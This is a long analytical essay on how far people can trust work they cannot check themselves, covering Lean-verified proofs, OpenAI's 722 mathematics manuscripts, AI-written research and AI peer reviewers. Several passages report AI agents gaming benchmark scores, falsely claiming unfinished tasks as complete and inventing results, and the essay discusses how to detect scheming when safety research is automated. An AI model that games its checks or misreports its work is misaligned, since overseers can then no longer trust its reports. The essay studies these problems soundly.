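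The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that nobody can survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning read through it and check each step. Mathematicians believe the part they can't survey because a computer ran and reported success. Tymoczko concluded that their belief rests partly on an experiment, and that accepting the theorem changes what counts as a proof. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius named Simon, whose proofs become too long for anyone else to follow. The others start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have much better grounds for believing that computers are reliable.

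The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. On his view, the computer gives mathematicians a new way of checking but doesn't change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that the experimental element was not new, because anyone who accepts a long hand calculation also relies on an assumption about the world, that the person doing it added and copied the figures correctly.

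Later events favour the replies. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error in the part of the proof done by hand, which Appel and Haken repaired. When four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in 1997, also using a computer, they remarked that as far as they knew nobody had checked the whole of the original hand-worked part. So the part people could read had not been especially safe. Tymoczko was right that belief in the theorem depends on facts about machines, but to judge whether the theorem is true, a reader needs to know how many errors each kind of check would catch, and tired people miss a lot of them. Mathematicians who cannot follow a proof do lose understanding, which is valuable apart from knowing that the theorem is true.

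In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof of the four color theorem in a system called Coq. A formal proof is a proof written in a language so exact that a small program can check every step. Readers could now rely on a single general-purpose checker that many people had tested on other mathematics, instead of programs that Appel and Haken, or their successors, had written for this one problem.

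### What Lean checks

Most of the recent AI proofs use Lean, a newer language of the same kind. A formal proof in Lean comes about like this.

1. Someone translates the claim into Lean. The formal statement uses definitions, such as what a prime number is, which usually come from a large shared library.
2. Someone writes a proof. It may be a person, an AI system or both, and they may use automatic routines that search for the small steps.
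3. Lean expands this into a complete proof, in which every step uses a rule of logic, an axiom (a basic assumption) or a theorem that already has a proof.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the complete proof. It accepts the proof only if each step follows and the last one is exactly the formal statement.
5. Anyone can run the check again and ask Lean which axioms the proof used. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. The list also exposes gaps, because Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and treats it as an extra axiom.

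If the kernel accepts a proof and the list of axioms is clean, the formal statement follows from those axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. The kernel or the computer could be faulty, but people can rerun the proof on other machines and with checkers that other programmers have written. So d is very close to 1 for errors of reasoning.

For errors of translation, d is zero because the kernel has no access to the claim that people had in mind. The formal statement may differ from that claim. It may include an extra condition, such as an unproved conjecture, that makes the result much weaker than it sounds. If two conditions contradict each other, no object satisfies both, and Lean will accept any conclusion drawn from them. An odd definition can cause the same problems, even if it is several files away from the theorem.

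The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem matters. It accepts a valid proof whether the result is 2 + 2 = 4 or one that mathematicians have wanted for a century, and sometimes people notice a proof's importance only later. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a *New Scientist* article, researchers including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed in December 2026 that a published OpenAI proof also settles a harder problem about the limits of computation, one that nobody had set the model.

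### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 10 is 3 + 7. Generations of mathematicians have failed to prove it. Here is an attempt to state it in Lean.

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (e : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - (p + q) = 0
```

The first line introduces an even whole number n greater than 2. The second is the claim that there are two primes, p and q, for which n − (p + q) is 0. In ordinary arithmetic this means that n equals p + q, so the translation looks right.

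It is wrong because ℕ contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. By convention, Lean gives 0 when a larger number in ℕ is subtracted from a smaller one. The statement therefore requires only two primes whose sum is *at least* n, which are easy to find because there are infinitely many primes. For n = 10, 11 and 11 work, since Lean calculates 10 − 22 as 0. The kernel accepts a proof of a few lines, and every step is correct, but the proof has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. Writing n = p + q on the second line would have stated the conjecture correctly.

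Slips like this matter more when AI systems attempt open problems in bulk, because a faulty statement is often much easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose 1% of the formal statements in a large collection are faulty, and a system proves all of those but only 5% of the rest. About 17% of its accepted proofs would then be proofs of faulty statements.

The remedy is for people who know the subject to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Five physicists did this for a result OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 about Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The result concerns the first half of a famous problem. That half asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the Lean version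 has about a million lines. The physicists checked that it corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. There is also a written proof of 1,147 pages, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". OpenAI had not released it by the time of that report.

The physicists' approach is reasonable if the only question is whether the theorem is true. They could have missed something in the definitions, but the committee has published the code, so other specialists can check.

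### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI has not always provided formal proofs. In February 2026 it published attempts at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such arguments are correct without expert review. In August OpenAI released a 249-page document containing ten more results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

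Its best-known result came on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that obeys them can start out smoothly and reach unlimited speed within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that a fluid can do this, some 88 hours after the first agents started. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and it denies an accusation that it used two mathematicians' ideas.

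The 17 hours may be as significant as the 88. Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that producing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, so mathematicians seldom bothered. If AI systems can do most of that work, a very strong check will take people far less effort.

The formal statement needs careful reading here too. The official problem offers four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, some combination of smooth starting motion and smooth outside force leads to a breakdown. OpenAI's agents proved C and D with a fluid that starts at rest and a force that sets it moving, so the result leaves open whether a fluid with no outside force can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* remarked that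 the published papers narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not.

On the day of the announcement, Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees" the proof is correct. Quanta Magazine was a little more careful, writing that the check gave mathematicians confidence in a result that still had to hold up to further scrutiny.

A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code does not correspond to the argument in its paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

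If Hansen is right, the main result still stands despite the mismatch, because the kernel checked the proof in the code. But the Lean check then doesn't support the argument in the paper, which is the one people have been trying to follow. A mathematician who uses a step from the paper in her own work would have to check it herself, and she might easily assume that Lean had already checked it.

### The 722 manuscripts

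On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in a public repository. They fall into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy.

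The claims include a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told Roberts that a human who had proved it would win "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics.

Fewer than half of the results come with Lean proofs, though sources disagree on the share. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted formal proofs for 127 of the 372 problems (34%). By late November, the repository's figure was about 42% of main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The share may have grown, because OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs, or the two counts may use different units. A company representative told Retraction Watch, which tracks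 withdrawn research, that about half of the results had been released without full verification. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company consulted outside mathematicians about how to release the papers, and promises better citations and clearer explanations.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. One contained a sign error, a plus swapped with a minus, that invalidated an argument. The other two relied on a construction that failed because of the same error. The company revised 14 more manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which cites Retraction Watch. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae, citing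 *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

The blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. A faithful formal version would have exposed the sign error, because the step that relied on the error would not have followed. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the formally verified papers first.

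### Why the failures matter too

OpenAI has not published the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants it to, and the formula for residual error gives a reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model finds correct proofs for 400 of 4,000 problems and writes plausible but wrong proofs for the other 3,600. A check that catches 90% of the wrong proofs accepts 360 of them, so 47% of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the model instead reports that it could not solve 3,500 of those problems and writes only 100 wrong proofs, the same check accepts ten of them, and 2.4% of the accepted proofs are wrong. Readers might not be able to tell the two cases apart from the accepted papers alone.

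Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on the model's instructions. According to news reports, OpenAI did not publish its prompts, but thezvi quotes a line from one that told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". An instruction like that could make the model less likely to report that it failed. However, thezvi also notes that the model spent much of its reasoning checking its own work, which would have removed some wrong proofs before anyone saw them.

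OpenAI published less information about its results than its advisers had asked for. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence is an independent panel of nine mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In guidelines of 29 September, it asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI gave only an average computing cost, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not follow the recommendation on prompts. Engadget also says the group "confirmed" the breakthroughs. That seems to be a mistake, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings, and the group itself called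 the release a beginning.

### How far independent checking has got

Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and some are very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Another mathematician, who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin" (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). The papers vary a good deal, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

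The rule for when AI saves time assumes that the same person bears the effort of drafting and checking. Here OpenAI produced the drafts, using three hours of computing for each, and left much of the checking to specialists who had not asked for the papers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. "Acceptance of these results by the community is going to take time," he told *New Scientist*, as quoted in Spanish by Infobae.

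Some people have tried to speed this up by asking another AI system. A writer in Information Age asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the most prominent results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That is weak evidence against the proof. A model may reject an unusual argument because it cannot follow it, even if the argument is correct, and nobody has measured how often models reject correct work this far beyond their own ability.

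thezvi makes a case for optimism. Plenty of mathematicians would love to catch OpenAI in a mistake, so if the papers were full of errors, people would have found many more by now. This was a thin argument within days of the release, when hardly anyone could have read a 100-page proof closely. It has grown stronger since. By late November Infobae still counted only three withdrawals, along with corrections to other papers, some of them for faults that had undermined the conclusions. But the argument has least force for the unreadable papers, where even a hostile expert may give up before reaching the error. Three withdrawals out of 722 is therefore a minimum and cannot serve as an estimate of the error rate.

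Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the papers without formal proofs. Readers have good grounds to believe a result once Lean has accepted the proof and specialists have agreed that the formal statement matches the claim. If a paper has only an informal argument that no specialist has managed to follow, readers can rely only on the model's track record, and OpenAI has not published enough of the model's failures for anyone to assess it.

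## Work that only expert judgement can assess

Most scholarship can't be checked mechanically, as the Lean kernel checks proofs. A historian's book on why a town's cotton mills closed can get every date, wage and quotation right and still be bad. She may blame foreign competition because she never read the owners' letters, which describe a bank failure, or she may have compared the town with neighbours that were nothing like it. A philosophy paper can be valid at every step but ignore the strongest objection to its first premise, and a policy analysis can add up the costs correctly but leave out the people who pay most of them. Catching such faults usually takes a reader who knows the subject, and two such readers may disagree.

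*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can say whether there is a bus in a photograph, though few people could define what a bus looks like. The difficult cases are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, so asking several of them would not have exposed the mistake. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

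Omissions are the hardest of these faults to catch, because a reader can't find them by checking what is on the page. If a survey cites 50 studies accurately and omits five that contradict it, she can check all 50 and find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, she has to know about the five already or repeat the search.

### Two transcripts of one trial

The legal scholar Orin Kerr describes an omission of his own in *What Do You Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (2026). In 2021 he published an article about Aaron Burr's 1807 treason trial, where lawyers argued over whether Burr's secretary had to testify about a letter in cipher. Kerr wanted to know how people then understood the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, and what it might mean for a suspect told to unlock a phone. He relied heavily on a shorthand transcript by a lawyer named Robertson, who claimed to have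 taken down everything. In 2025 Kerr learned that another lawyer, Carpenter, had also published a transcript. Checking every quotation in Kerr's article against Robertson's transcript would not have revealed that Carpenter's existed.

A quick look at a few passages showed that the transcripts were not identical. If they differed on an important argument, Kerr could no longer be confident in his reconstruction. He felt obliged to compare them, but each was hundreds of pages long and he kept putting it off. In March 2026 he decided to try an AI system.

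Kerr's *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (2026) recounts about 30 rounds of prompting with Claude Opus 4.6 over a few hours. The model at first declined to compare the two books because the task was too big. Later it kept getting page numbers wrong, and Kerr kept finding errors when he spot-checked its work. He made more progress once he found it could put images of the matching passages side by side. Only about a third of these pairs were right at first, so he repeatedly sent it back to correct them. He ended up with a 22-page memo reporting that the two transcripts matched on every point of substance.

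The side-by-side images made part of the work much quicker to check. Kerr could see at a glance whether two passages made the same argument, without searching two long books for them. But the memo's main conclusion is that there are no important differences, and matching pairs cannot establish that, however many there are. Kerr also asked the model to list any legal source or argument that appeared in only one transcript. If the model missed one, the list would not reveal the omission. To be sure the list was complete, Kerr would have to read both transcripts, which he wanted to avoid.

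Kerr could test the memo with less work by reading 20 pages of each transcript closely, listing every difference and counting how many are in the memo. If he found ten and the memo had six, he should expect a good many to be missing elsewhere. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate, and the one difference that matters might be harder to spot than the rest, but it could reveal omissions that he can't find by checking the memo's quotations.

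Kerr asked his readers what he should do with the memo. He could keep it as a private guide for reading the transcripts himself, which is how he uses memos from research assistants, or he could post it as a preprint on SSRN or offer it to a journal. He leaned towards doing the comparison himself if it wouldn't take too long, and otherwise posting the memo with his own introduction, clearly labelled as written by AI. He was also unsure whether he counted as its author. Both plans seem reasonable, though someone who reads with a list of expected matches may pay less attention to the pages between them.

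Kerr could at least read both transcripts if he had to. A month earlier, his *How AI Tools Can Help With Legal History Research* (2026) discussed older sources in Latin and Law French, the mixed language of early English law reports. A scholar who can't read Law French couldn't check the matching passages.

### Answering questions that someone else has chosen

Adam Unikowsky, who argues cases before the US Supreme Court, writes in *Automating oral argument* that courts should allow "robot lawyers" to address them. He tested this by giving an AI system the questions that the justices had asked at a real argument and comparing its answers with the human lawyer's. The trade site Above the Law reported that the AI passed, in *You Can Replace Supreme Court Lawyers With AI Now. Honestly, That Tracks*.

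This was one lawyer's assessment, made while he was arguing for the idea. The test also left out much of the judgement that legal work requires. The justices had already decided which questions mattered, but a lawyer advising a client has to notice questions that nobody has asked.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a law journal article, criticises proposals to have LLMs interpret legal texts. It argues that the experiments supporters cite give brittle and often arbitrary results, and it questions whether the methods measure what they are supposed to measure. Better models could make the results reliable without resolving the second problem. Suppose that, however the question is worded, a model's answer is that a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles. That may be good evidence of how people use the word "vehicle" in the model's training text, but a judge also has to decide whether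 common usage should settle the case.

### What the original researchers thought

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use per question, along with processors for running experiments and access to the web. For each question, one of the original researchers, who had already spent months on it, then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a top conference.

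Both reviewers rejected the papers. One paper addressed a question about the personas, or characters, that language models can adopt, and it scored 2 out of 6. The other, which scored 1, was meant to provide a way to detect when the data reaching a model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

The engineering was much better than the research. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and supplied code to reproduce their results. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nearly all expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' literature surveys impressed both reviewers, who thought the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own starting ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial data and abandoned them too soon. The agent working on the detector considered six approaches, rejected them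 all within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Each failed experiment might be genuine, but checking them one at a time would not reveal that six failures are too few to support the conclusion.

Both agents used less than half their budget for model use, yet neither started again with a new approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent spent the whole budget in just over two days, but again ran experiments too small to settle the question.

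Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a superintelligence. They plan to repeat the work with newer models. Success on harder engineering tasks would not show that those models had overcome the weakness they found, because that weakness was in judgement.

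### AI-written papers under peer review

Some developers have sent AI-written papers to reviewers who did not know the papers' origin. Kirgis and colleagues describe two successes. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew that paper, as they had agreed in advance. Another company, Intology, reported that the main ACL conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi in 2025, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

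Acceptance at a conference is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it sounds. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers had two committees independently review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Because few papers are accepted, that much disagreement affects a large share of them. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250, then each rejects 125 of the papers the other accepts, or half. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If a mediocre paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one in.

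Rejections can be uninformative too. HeadTopics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革*, a Japanese news summary, describes two AI-written papers that the engineering journal IEEE Access rejected. An experimenter produced the first with more than 20 prompts, and an automatic check found invented references in it. A system of four cooperating agents called FARS produced the other within a day. The journal objected that most of its references were to preprints, and its figures contained random dots and lines with meaningless labels. A careful person with no expertise in the field could have noticed most of this, so we can infer little from the rejections about whether the science was any good.

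### The same model with a measurable target

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, which are ways AI systems fail to behave as their developers intend, such as flattering users or obeying disguised harmful requests. They asked agents to find training methods that reduce each failure in a small model. The agents worked in teams of five for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

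After every attempt the agents received a score. On each benchmark, or standard test, it measured the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to 100% a method closed, so raising a model's score from 40% to 70% counted as closing half. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it a third. The agents could not see the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

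On the hidden benchmark, the leading methods did better than the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the top scorer would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct contest. Still, luck on the visible benchmarks can't easily explain the gains on the hidden one. Two of the three authors have Anthropic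 affiliations, and the agents ran on an Anthropic model.

Kirgis and colleagues used the same model in their main experiments, so its general ability can't explain why one project succeeded and the other failed. The standards were different, since improving a score is easier than writing a paper for a top conference. The agents improving a score also needed less judgement, because they could see from a low score that a method had failed and try another within the hour. No score could show the agent studying personas whether its question was interesting or its examples were representative.

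People had supplied that judgement in advance by choosing the benchmarks. Their choice mattered a great deal, because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better result by chance.

### What AI reviewers catch

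If expert judgement is scarce, AI might supply some of it. ICLR received 19,814 submissions for its 2026 conference and needed about 80,000 reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that AI wrote about 21% of that year's reviews in full. The estimate comes from an industry report that was not peer reviewed.

Authors and reviewers often like AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI, another large AI conference, which used a leading model with web search and programming tools. In 5,834 responses to an optional survey, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Respondents may have been unusually enthusiastic, and an author may be satisfied with a review that missed an error if she didn't notice the error either.

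Researchers can measure this better by planting errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 contradictions into 55 papers submitted to ICLR and gave them to two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the paper's claims. With the ordinary instructions, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a reported fall in accuracy where the tables showed a rise. The models' scores also did little to separate good papers from bad. Human reviewers gave clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear accepts 6.8, but the models' averages stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 whatever the paper's quality. Adding a prestigious university to the author's name made no difference.

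Newer models vary widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve reviewing systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent preprints. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught, so knowing that an AI reviewed a paper means very little unless the reader knows which AI. Forcing one system to look up the cited works gave it a large lead on citation errors in astrophysics preprints, but in machine learning preprints it had no clear lead over the best single model.

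The planted errors in this benchmark all had a definite location in the text, so a high score would show that a system can find a wrong number, but not that it would notice a missing source. Kirgis and colleagues offer some evidence on broader judgement, because AI reviewers also assessed their agents' papers. These reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that examples were hand-picked. But they listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave serious and minor objections about the same weight, responding with added caveats. The agents' own reviewer rightly never recommended acceptance, but it judged only two papers, both bad, so we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

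### When several models agree

A reader might ask several models and believe what most of them say. This helps only if one model would have caught another's mistake, as Goldman argued about the guru's disciples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

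Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Tempting wrong answers tempt people as well, so even people answering independently would agree more often than if they picked at random. But a reader who relies on the agreement is misled whatever its cause.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of such questions correctly. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, only 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. About 8% of the answers they agree on would then be wrong. Agreement still makes an answer more likely to be right, but the error rate is four times what a reader would calculate by assuming independent, random errors.

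*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern, with models that got a legal question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak models probably pulled the vote down, but 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time if their errors were independent.

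At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one. This suggests it would be better to collect the objections from several AI reviewers and have a person check each one. In Alharbi's test, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the contradictory numbers in papers without figures and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%, so a vote between them would have discarded useful criticism. Objections are often much easier to check than to think of. If an AI review had mentioned the second transcript to Kerr in 2021, he could have confirmed in a library catalogue that it existed.

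### Handing over safety research

Some AI developers and researchers hope AI systems will do more and more of the research on making later systems safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think this is an especially hard case. Their argument applies even if the AI doesn't mislead anyone on purpose.

The research has to estimate, with good calibration, how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Nobody can safely find out by putting a very capable system where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models built to misbehave, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. That judgement is fuzzy, and people may be bad at it. In most fields later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone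 noticed the error.

Human researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect it to be worse with AI. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could read the name. AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and studies by copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots.

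Shared blind spots matter most when someone adds up the evidence. Suppose ten tests always clear a safe system and each catch a scheming one half the time. If the tests are independent, a reader who began at even odds and saw all ten clear the system should put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would clear any system, the chance of scheming is about 9%. A summary that treated the tests as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of more than 90, even if all ten reports were accurate.

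Chen and colleagues offer a partial reply. Many known failures are measurable, and agents can already reduce them. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and raised that version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. An agent has no score to improve if nobody has thought of a failure or built a test for it.

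Another reply is that a system trained on tasks people can judge may also become good at tasks they can't, but this is hard to confirm without a way to judge those tasks. Other researchers propose breaking a difficult question into parts that people can assess, for example by having two AI systems debate it until they reach a single point of dispute. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help if the parts are easier. But some parts will still need expert judgement, and nobody has a good method for combining the answers when their errors are connected.

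Current evidence is mixed on how visible the errors are. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. In the longer research projects, Kirgis and colleagues found five cases where a subordinate agent had invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. People could recognise these errors by reading the logs. The argument for a hard case mainly concerns errors that reviewers would miss even after reading the logs, and these counts can't include them.

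Researchers can study such work indirectly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in a body of research and seeing which ones reviewers miss, or giving non-specialists AI help with questions that specialists can already answer. The second test would show whether the help makes people more accurate or only more confident, at least on questions with known answers.

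## Vouching and responsibility: can an AI give its word?

A reader who cannot check a piece of work can still ask whether anyone has vouched for it. The councillor's two engineers both signed their reports. If the bridge falls down a month after one of them called it sound, she can demand an explanation, the council can sue him, and other engineers will remember. An AI system could write the same report, but it would be much less clear who had given their word.

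### What a person adds by telling you

Philosophers disagree about whether the engineer's word has any value beyond its value as evidence. In one tradition, it has none. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) traces this view to David Hume, who thought people believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. In Elizabeth Fricker's modern version, the hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. A friend who reports a flying saucer may be joking, confused or right, and the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about.

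If testimony is only evidence, a machine's output may be as good as a person's. Fricker's test is awkward to apply because it is unclear what sincerity would mean for an LLM, but a hearer might accept some other explanation of why its statements tend to be true. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, cites a proposal of this kind by He and Yang. They think that if a machine is robustly disposed to be truthful and cautious, a belief based on its statement is justified unless something counts against it.

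Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that the evidence view leaves out what is special about telling. A boot print under a window is evidence that someone stood there, but it is worth much less if a detective learns that somebody put it there for her to find. By contrast, a neighbour who says he saw a man at the window tells her something only because he speaks deliberately and means her to take his word for it. If he had mumbled the sentence in his sleep, she might have learned something, but he would not have told her anything. On Moran's account, a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe a claim by taking responsibility for its truth. Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) similarly treats telling as an invitation, which the hearer may accept if she has no good reason for doubt. Declining it can insult the speaker, unlike double-checking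 a thermometer.

Philosophers call this the assurance view. Jennifer Lackey objected that an assurance is worthless from someone who is usually wrong. She also pointed out that an eavesdropper has as good a reason to believe the neighbour as the detective has, although the neighbour assured only the detective. If the only question is whether there was a man at the window, the assurance seems to add little beyond the neighbour's reliability. But only the detective can complain if the neighbour made the story up. A speaker who expects to answer for a claim also has a reason to check it first, so his willingness to give his word is itself some evidence that the claim is true, even for the eavesdropper.

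Present AI systems probably can't give an assurance in Moran's sense. Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate. He assumes that current systems have no intentions, though some philosophers disagree. Others have responded by widening the definitions or coining new terms, such as Ori Freiman's "AI-testimony". Bell prefers to keep the old definitions and treat an AI system as if it were a testifier, as a scientist uses a model that resembles its target in some respects. The councillor could then ask some of the questions she would ask of a witness, such as whether the report contradicts itself, and drop those that don't fit an AI, such as whether its author would be ashamed to lie.

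### A thermometer, an encyclopedia and a speech

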